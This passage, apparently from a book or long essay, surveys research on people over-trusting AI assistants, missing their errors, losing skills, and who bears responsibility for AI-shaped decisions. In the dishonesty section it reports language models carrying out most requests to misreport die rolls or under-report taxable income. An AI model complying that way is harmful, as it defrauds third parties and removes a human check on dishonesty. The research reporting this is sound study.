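Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) tested people who, unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiters, didn't know how often their AI was right. Its three experiments involved 1,372 people and used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

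Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The table shows how often people solved the puzzles in the first and third experiments, and how often those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers.

| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Followed a wrong answer |
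|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% | 80% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% | 80% |
| Third, with pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% | 58% |

The accuracy figures include people who had the chatbot available but didn't use it. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers, and they rejected its wrong answers only somewhat more often than its right ones.

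People with access to this assistant still solved more puzzles overall (51 per cent on average) than people without it, because a right answer helped them more than a wrong one hurt. If they behaved the same way regardless of its accuracy, an assistant that was right more than about 36 per cent of the time would leave them better off. A much more reliable one would help a great deal, although they would still miss most of its errors.

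People with access were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without. Their confidence didn't fall noticeably as they received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after each puzzle, people were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. But when the assistant was available, a rating 10 points higher went with 22 per cent greater odds of a right answer, so confidence was still some guide to which answers to check.

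The second experiment gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle. Their accuracy without the assistant fell from 47 to 33 per cent. People who consulted it at least twice scored 71 per cent under time pressure when it was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 per cent without a time limit. An assistant can therefore greatly help or harm someone in a hurry, depending on how reliable it is. But the people who consulted it chose to do so, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

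In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, up from 20 per cent, and followed slightly more of its right ones. Because pay and feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects, though the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that money alone can make people rely on an AI less. Accuracy without the assistant also rose by 22 points, so part of the improvement had little to do with judging the assistant. People may have thought harder, or learned that the obvious answer was usually wrong.

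### Surrender or reasonable trust

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They reserve "cognitive offloading" for cases in which a person uses a tool but keeps reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people who surrender adopt the AI's decision without realising they have handed it over.

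The researchers looked at puzzles on which people consulted the assistant and it was wrong. In 73 per cent of these cases, people followed the wrong answer, which the researchers counted as surrender. In 20 per cent, people rejected it and gave the right answer, which the researchers counted as offloading. In the rest, people rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

This measure records only people's answers, although surrender is defined by how they reached them. It would count someone as having surrendered even if she had read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, or had good reason to trust the assistant. Suppose she expects to solve 46 per cent of such puzzles and thinks, from experience, that assistants solve 90 per cent. If exactly one of them is right and she has no other clue, the odds are about ten to one that it is the assistant, so following it would be sensible.

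The measure also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone, since the assistant gave wrong answers that already tempt people. In the first experiment, the assistant's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points. If they affected only people who consulted the assistant, accuracy in that group fell by about 27 points. That is a large effect, but far smaller than the 80 per cent rate of following wrong answers might suggest.

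Shaw and Nave argue that feedback helps to separate the two explanations, because people who defer only as far as they think an AI is accurate should stop after seeing it fail. With feedback, people followed 58 per cent of wrong answers instead of 80. But each person saw only a few errors, which might not outweigh years of good experience with similar assistants. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender isn't inherently irrational and can be the best choice where the system is more accurate. So their data show that people often fail to catch errors, but not how many of those people had stopped thinking.

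*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that are a better test because they varied how often the assistant was right. Students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model. The model argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

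In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so agreeing with the model meant giving up a correct answer. The figures are for students who talked with the model.

| | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students got no feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

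Students who got feedback trusted the model much less if it had been wrong, as they reasonably should. The model's record made no detectable difference to students who got no feedback. Feedback also meant that a good record could be harmful, since students who had seen the model be right four times were the most likely to give up a right answer when the model disagreed.

Jones and colleagues also replaced the conversation with a single line stating the model's answer. This persuaded 17 per cent of students, while a conversation persuaded 42 per cent. Many students therefore seem to have been responding to the arguments, or at least to how convincing they sounded, rather than simply adopting whatever the AI said.

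Some people do trust an assistant more than its record justifies. The last question in the first experiment was one the students were unsure about. They had seen the model get four out of four answers wrong, yet 61 per cent ended up agreeing with it, when about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. With only two possible answers, they had good reason to suspect whichever one it favoured. But the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, so the experiments don't estimate how often people trust ordinary assistants too much.

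### Who bothers to check

In most of these experiments, people had no outside source to check the assistant's answers against. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people use the web and other AI tools while they answered six factual questions. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was right half the time. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

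Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. People with limited time would find more errors by checking the answers most likely to be wrong. However, participants earned 10p for each question they answered, apparently whether or not they were right, so they had little to gain from checking.

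People who checked with another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. They chose their own sources, so this doesn't establish that a second AI is the better check. It does suggest that people can consult another source and still miss an error.

### Missed errors in medicine and code review

Professionals also miss the assistant's errors, and looking only at their average performance can hide this. In the pathology experiment, the AI reduced the specialists' average error, but when they switched sides of the 25 per cent threshold, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

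Evidence from everyday work is harder to interpret, because somebody first has to find out which answers were wrong. The study of people who reviewed AI-written code, for example, had no count of the bugs they missed. Their comments could have become rarer because the code had improved or because its bugs had become harder to spot.

Planted errors avoid this problem. The testers refused only 14 per cent of dangerous commands, which gives a rough estimate of *d* for someone reading approval prompts. With the office manager's figures, a check that weak would be worth doing only if more than 18 per cent of the assistant's answers were wrong.

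### Why early delegation hides errors

A person who has her own answer can compare it with the assistant's and recheck the cases where they disagree. In the earlier example of 100 X-rays, the assistant got 15 wrong, and the doctor was right on 10 of those. If she reads the X-rays first, she and the assistant disagree on 25, and the assistant is wrong on 10 of them, or 40 per cent. On the other 75, it is wrong on 5, or less than 7 per cent.

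If she reads only the assistant's answers, she can't tell those 25 cases from the rest. Making her own reading takes time, and it can't reveal the five errors that she and the assistant share. It is worthwhile only if the harm from the errors it does reveal would outweigh the time it takes.

People need some knowledge of a subject to recognise a bad answer. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students had felt sure of their answer to the opening question. When the model disagreed with them, it persuaded 84 per cent of them if it was right and 57 per cent if it was wrong. On the last question, where they were unsure, it was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that people resist a false argument better when they already know something that contradicts it. Someone who delegates before learning about a subject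 has less knowledge to check the answer against.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. If the head teacher asks the assistant to compare reading schemes before she has read about any, she can still check the prices against the brochures, but checking the figures won't show her that the table leaves out a criterion. A teacher who had used one of the schemes might notice the gap at once.

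## What happens to the skills people stop using

If assistants do more of the work of comparing reading schemes, an experienced teacher may slowly lose the ability to do it herself, and a new teacher may never gain it. Either may also give up sooner when she has to work without an assistant.

Losing a skill, failing to learn one and giving up on a task are often all called deskilling, but each needs different evidence. To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without the assistant before they start using it and again later. They also need a comparison group that never used it, because performance can drop for other reasons. Beginners have no earlier score to compare against, so researchers have to give some learners an assistant at random and check whether they end up knowing less than the others. This makes a failure to learn easier to miss outside an experiment.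 *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls the loss of an existing skill the most visible of these harms, because earlier assessments had recorded the skill. To study giving up, researchers need a task that people are free to abandon and a way to tell unwillingness from inability.

### Working alone after working with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the solution on request. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. The second experiment repeated this after a short preliminary test. The third used reading comprehension, with five questions before the assistant disappeared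 and three after.

| Final three questions | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.239).

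The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could solve three by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 6 of the 191 people with the assistant and 43 of the 163 without it, so the comparison group lost far more of its weakest members. The second experiment excluded people based on the preliminary test instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6.

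These results don't show that anyone lost a skill, because people who used the assistant may have learned less in those 15 minutes. People without it had just attempted every problem themselves and had seen the right solution whenever they got one wrong, so they had more practice.

Skipping is hard to interpret too. Liu and colleagues treat it as a measure of motivation independent of ability, because wrong answers weren't penalised. But someone who hasn't practised a method has less reason to expect to succeed, and participants earned the same whether they tried or not. Skipping also explains only part of the gap. In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant solved about 71 per cent of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83 per cent for the others.

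In the second experiment, people who had the assistant also reported how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so these results can't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. Those who ignored the assistant (third row) worked unaided, just like those who never had it, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher. Unless this was chance, they must have been better at fractions or keener to begin with. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints. The groups did not differ significantly on the preliminary test, but it had only three easy problems.

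Liu and colleagues tested people right after the assistant was removed, so they couldn't tell whether the effect would last until the next day or build up over months of use.

### Learning something new

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of chatbot help with school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school attended four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session they practised, then sat an exam without any aids. They were randomly assigned to practise with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a guarded version that gave hints but withheld the answer, or only their notes and textbook.

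KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17 per cent worse on the exam. Students with the guarded tutor solved 127 per cent more and did about as well on the exam as those without AI. The guarded tutor therefore seems to have prevented the harm, but it produced no detectable gain in learning, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have overestimated both chatbots.

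Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among working programmers. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python software library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. In Anthropic's summary, the group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance.

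The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, likely because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them. This matters because programmers need the same ability to check code that an AI has written.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and grouped the assistant's users by how they worked. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent. Another four, who kept asking it to find and fix their errors, averaged 24 per cent and were the slowest. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 per cent. Across all 24 users, the 12 who used the assistant partly to understand the code averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as people without AI, while the other 12 averaged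 about 33 per cent. The groups are tiny and nobody assigned people to them, so the results are a good source of ideas about how to use an assistant but weak evidence that any of them works.

The quiz came minutes after the task, but there is some evidence on longer periods. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, cite a trial by Barcaui in which students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered significantly less 45 days later than those who had studied without it. Usage records cover longer periods but make causes harder to establish. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found differences in how cohorts of learners practised that were consistent with AI use, but its tests could not establish that AI caused them.

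Two well-known studies from 2025 provide weaker evidence of skill loss. In a survey by Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin note that such surveys may not capture cause and effect, and people can put less effort into a task without losing the ability to do it. Kosmyna and colleagues used EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain, to study people writing essays with and without an assistant. Liu and colleagues list this among the studies with small samples. Even a clear difference in brain activity wouldn't show that anyone had become a worse writer, because one would expect the brain to be less active while a tool does part of the work.

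### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas in late 2021. The system was on some days and off others. In examinations without it, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 per cent of the time in the three months before the system arrived, and 22.4 per cent of the time in the three months after.

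All the doctors began using AI at about the same time, so the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened to their skill that winter without it. The alternating days determined only which patients were examined with AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could explain some of the drop, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

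Two other figures make the result harder to interpret. When the doctors did have AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone in the autumn. They may have become worse even with help, or these patients may have had fewer adenomas. After adjustment, this difference could be due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall in the unassisted examinations.

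A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after it was withdrawn. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rates before and after AI were about the same.

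This trial also lacked a group that never used AI. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and the margin of error for the experienced ones includes a fall to about 23 per cent. But Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both studies could be right. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If detection recovers after doctors stop using AI, the Polish result would look more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill.

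Other evidence from medicine is mixed. Caosun and Aral cite a year-long study of cancer specialists that describes a gradual dulling of expert judgment as "intuition rust". *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI went on to do better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. So far, the evidence that people learn less when an assistant does the work for them is good, and much stronger than the evidence that experts forget what they already know.

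### How lost skill leads to more delegation

If people do lose skill, the next delegation becomes more sensible. When the head teacher worked out which reading scheme would be cheapest, she got such sums right nine times in ten, and her check caught half of the assistant's errors. Suppose that after some years of delegating she gets only seven in ten right and catches only a fifth of the errors. With the formulas from Huang and colleagues, and an error that costs 600 minutes, the expected costs in minutes become:

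| | With her old skill | After losing some of it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it herself | 180 | 300 |
| Handing it over unchecked | 130 | 130 |
| Handing it over and checking | 108 | 138 |

She used to do best by checking. Now she loses more by checking than she saves, so she does best to skip it, and the share of answers that stay wrong rises from 11 to 20 per cent. Doing the sum herself would restore some of her skill, but it has become by far the most burdensome option. She can make the best available choice every time and still end up worse off than when she started.

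Caosun and Aral model how far such a decline would go. If a worker uses AI for a share *u* of her work, her skill *S* changes at the rate

κ[(1 − *u*)*M* − *S*],

where *M* is the highest skill she could reach and κ is the speed at which people learn and forget. Her skill settles at (1 − *u*)*M*, so someone who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill. If κ is 0.3 a year, one of the values they use, a worker who starts at her full potential of 100 would be at 87 after one year and 61 after five.

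These numbers follow from the assumptions and are not measurements. The equation treats all use of AI as time without practice, but the programmers who asked only about concepts were practising while they used AI. It also leaves out checking, where much of the harm in the head teacher's case arises.

The model is more useful for working out when losing skill leads to losing more. Where skilled people gain the most from AI, the loss tends to correct itself, because a worker who loses skill gets less out of the AI, uses it less and recovers through practice. Where the AI mostly replaces skill, the least skilled workers gain the most from it, so they use it more and lose more skill. In one example of this kind, workers who start below about a third of their potential eventually lose the skill completely, while those who start above that level reach their full potential. A small difference at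 the start, such as a few months of practice before the AI arrives, could therefore determine whether a worker keeps the skill.

How much skill a worker loses also depends on who decides how much she uses AI. In another example, a manager who expects to stay for three years benefits from the extra output and leaves before the loss of skill shows. The manager would have the worker use AI for 26 per cent of the work, while the worker, who is planning a ten-year career, would choose 14 per cent. The manager's choice leaves her with about 75 per cent of her potential skill, compared with 86 per cent under her own choice.

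*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who rely on AI more when assisted work seems to go better than their own. The model has two stable outcomes, one of which leaves people with little skill, and a more capable AI can lead more people to that one. If people instead delegate a fixed share of their work, skill settles at a single level. The experiment by Yu and colleagues provides some evidence for the first step, because people who had just used an assistant chose it more often for later tasks. But it didn't measure their skill, so it can't confirm the rest.

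### Skills that are worth keeping

Many lost skills don't matter. Suppose a driver has used satellite navigation for ten years and can no longer find her way across the city without it. She still chooses where to go, she can see whether she has arrived, and if her phone dies she will only be late. Keeping up the skill would take more time than it would save her. A ship's officer who could lose the satellite signal far from land has a much better reason to practise navigating without it.

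The driver is safe because she has kept the skills the navigation depends on. If an assistant takes over more than choosing a route, a person may need to practise setting the goal, judging the result or stepping in when the assistant fails.

Setting goals is probably the worst skill to lose, because an assistant can only make up for it by deciding what the person should want. If the head teacher stops thinking about what reading lessons are for, she can't tell whether the assistant has chosen the right criteria. These experiments don't show whether delegation weakens this ability, because they tested fractions, reading, code and polyp detection, all of which have right answers.

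The ability to judge results matters most where nothing else would reveal a mistake. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI as a crutch may never build the basic skills they need to use it well. This argument is persuasive for a programmer who has to approve an AI's code, but less so if a test or a second AI system catches errors more reliably than the programmer would. As these checks improve, the programmer may need to know less about individual lines of code and more about whether the program does what its users need.

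Someone also has to be able to take over if the assistant fails, but this is rarely a reason for everyone to stay in practice. Suppose a company has a one in 20 chance each year of an outage that would cost it £40,000 unless somebody could run the payroll by hand. Keeping one person in practice is worth up to £2,000 a year, and a second person adds little. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that a firm gives up output when it keeps someone involved in work that AI does better. The skill is also valuable to the worker if she changes jobs, so she may have a reason to share the cost.

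Children may need a skill that adults can safely forget, because they use it to learn the next one. An accountant who has become slow at adding fractions has lost little, but Liu and colleagues argue that a pupil who never learned to add them will struggle with algebra, even if she never needs to add a fraction at work.

### Keeping the practice

The guarded tutor shows that an assistant can help without lowering exam scores. Hints can also improve learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no help with mathematics problems. People with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than people without help, and about as much as those with the tutors' hints. The guarded tutor may have produced no such gain partly because students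 in the comparison group had their notes and textbooks.

Another approach is to have people try a problem before they see the answer. Educational researchers such as Manu Kapur have argued that struggling with a problem can prepare someone to understand the solution. The experiments by Liu and colleagues offer some indirect support. Their comparison group saw the correct solution only after a wrong attempt, while the others could see it before trying. The comparison group did better later, but the groups also differed in that only the others had an assistant taken away.

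Anthropic mentions that Claude Code and ChatGPT already have learning modes that aim to build understanding. But people have to choose these modes, and most of the people who had an assistant for fraction problems used it to get answers. Liu and colleagues doubt that such features will do much while users can still get a full answer by asking. Schools can turn off full answers, but employers with deadlines have less reason to.

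People who want to keep a skill could set aside a fixed share of the work to do alone. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, fixing the share removes the second, low-skill outcome. This may not be enough, since the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and still found fewer adenomas on those days than before. But they at least had a measure that could reveal a decline.

The head teacher does not need to practise comparing prices. But if she wants her deputy to be able to choose a reading scheme after she retires, she could ask him to write down his criteria and score two schemes before he uses the assistant. He could then ask it what he missed.

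## Who answers for a decision an assistant shaped

If the reading scheme turns out badly, the school's governors will ask the head teacher why she chose it. Her name is on the order, and the assistant has no job to lose. Whether they can fairly blame her depends on how much of the choice she made herself.

### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually require knowledge and control before they hold someone responsible for an action. According to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), this means the person must know the relevant facts and be able to decide freely between suitable alternatives. If she meets these conditions, others can fairly ask her to explain herself, or fairly resent or praise what she did.

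Delegating early weakens both. Suppose the assistant left the neighbouring school's scheme off the shortlist and gave test results and ease of teaching equal weight. If the head teacher hasn't read anything about reading schemes, she doesn't know that another candidate exists or that different weights would change the winner. She can still reject the recommendation, but she can only choose from the three other schemes on the list. The order form doesn't show how long she spent on the question.

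Ignorance doesn't always excuse people. We blame a driver who didn't know his brakes were worn if he had skipped the inspection. The head teacher could have asked what the comparison left out, so the governors can reasonably blame her for not asking. They would have a weaker case if she had asked and the assistant had given her a wrong answer that she couldn't easily check.

### The responsibility gap

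Matthias argues that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for the results as long as the machine works as the manufacturer specified. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is to blame.

A machine that learns while in use may fit neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nobody had enough control to answer for the result, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

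A similar problem can arise even if the assistant doesn't learn on the job. Its developer has never heard of the head teacher's school, and she can't predict what the assistant will tell her. But even when no one can fairly be blamed, the victim may still be compensated. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and made the airline pay. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that delegation to a language model involves no liability and no recourse. That claim is too sweeping for cases like this one, but it is closer to the truth when someone asks a general-purpose assistant whether to leave her job.

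Critics of Matthias reply that people can be held responsible for choosing to delegate. Someone who lets an unpredictable system decide usually knows that it is unpredictable and accepts the risk to save time, much as she would accept a risk if she lent her car to a stranger. The same goes for the company that released the system and the manager who told staff to use it. On this view there is no responsibility gap, because the people who made those earlier choices are responsible for the system's decision.

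This seems right where people know what they are handing over. It works less well for the head teacher, who thought she was asking for a comparison and didn't realise she had also handed over the choice of criteria. It also makes her responsible for delegating the decision rather than for how the scheme turns out. If two head teachers accept an assistant's pick without reading about the schemes, and only one scheme fails, the governors will probably question only the head teacher whose scheme failed. But both took the same risk, so if the fault lies in the delegation, they are equally at fault.

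### Taking the blame for the system

Even when several people share responsibility, the wrong person may be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the person nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This human operator has limited control but takes the blame, which protects the system.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she also points to the control room, which had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had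 also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

Elish also describes the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that her phone had distracted her, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a car drive itself.

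An employee who approves an agent's commands all day could end up in a similar position. Only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a planted dangerous command, so her approval adds little safety, but it gives her employer someone to blame. The head teacher has less of an excuse, because she had weeks to choose a scheme and nobody made her accept the first table she saw.

### What a signature still proves

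Asking a person for her reasons may not reveal whether she made a decision herself. In the coin-flip trial, most of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments and few mentioned the agent, so nearly all of them could have passed as people who had done the analysis themselves.

They weren't necessarily hiding anything, since someone who explains why a statistical method suits the data doesn't usually add who suggested it. People may also fail to notice what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students, but the students admitted it, while most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgment. So asking people to declare how much they used AI won't reliably solve the problem,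 and Turner also doubts that such declarations give a complete picture.

A written justification is still useful, because a reader can check whether the argument is sound regardless of who or what produced it. But it can't prove that the author considered the alternatives. To find that out, the governors would do better to ask the head teacher a question her report doesn't cover, such as which scheme would be best if the school cared more about reading at home. She might have asked the assistant that too, but she would at least have thought about the question.

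KIberblick reports that the trial's researchers similarly concluded that a signature is becoming weaker evidence of independent judgment. But a signature also commits the signer to explain the decision and put it right if it is wrong, and that commitment is just as strong when an assistant did most of the thinking. The danger is that people will treat the signature as proof that somebody checked the decision.

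### Vague instructions and dishonesty

An assistant could also help someone who wants a dishonest result but doesn't want to ask for it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-roll task. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

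Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report them, and instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data for it to learn from, or setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, had nearly the same results.

| How the rolls were reported | People who were fully honest |
|---|---|
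| By the participant | 95% |
| By a program, following the participant's rules | About 75% |
| By a program, trained on data the participant chose | About 50% |
| By a program, given a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A person who cheats by writing rules has to state that a two should become a six, while someone using the dial only has to ask for profit. The scoring somewhat exaggerates this contrast because it counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest, so anyone who left the dial near accuracy was scored as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead. Participants could make at most 60 cents, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people behave when their careers are at stake.

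The results were less alarming when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as most users of assistants do. In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a language model. By their own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask for significantly more from the model than from the human. A free-form request can be as vague as a dial, so vagueness alone doesn't seem to make people dishonest, and having a control marked "profit" may also matter.

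The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in a second task, where cheating meant under-reporting income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross. In the die-roll task, three of the four models usually still cheated when reminded about fairness and integrity, and mostly stopped only when each request ended with an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls.

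The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The result still matters because delegating to people provides a check, almost by accident. A manager who wants false figures normally needs a subordinate to produce them, and the subordinate may refuse or report her. That check disappears if an assistant does as it is told, though the conversation may leave better evidence than a spoken request would.

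Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people let artificial agents play for them in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Köbis and colleagues suggest designing systems so that people can't easily claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction. For example, a head teacher who asks an assistant to make the school's results look good for the governors should have to say whether they want a clearer chart or want the weakest class left out.

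### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. A company may not be able to avoid these rules just by having an employee sign off on each case.

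In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company that supplies a score to deny responsibility for the decision based on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, since the agency would deny having decided anything and the bank wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

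The ruling recognises in law that an earlier step can settle a later one, but leaves open how strongly the later step must depend on the earlier one. An employer who always interviews the people an assistant ranks highest may be following it blindly, or may have checked each ranking and agreed. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and a 2025 law made the test whether there was "meaningful human involvement", which raises the same difficulty.

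Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and school admissions, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so anyone who has to comply should check the Act's current text. Neither law is likely to cover the choice of a reading scheme, because it isn't a decision about a particular person.

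Courts have held lawyers responsible for filings they prepared with AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the filing, trusting his colleague. The judge saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The fine was also for standing by the cases after others had questioned them. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a judge in Alabama concluded that fines weren't enough of a deterrent, and she publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case.

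Penalties for citing nonexistent cases are fair because a lawyer can check in minutes whether a case exists. They would not apply to a lawyer who let an assistant choose which argument to make and then checked every citation.

### Oversight that people can't perform

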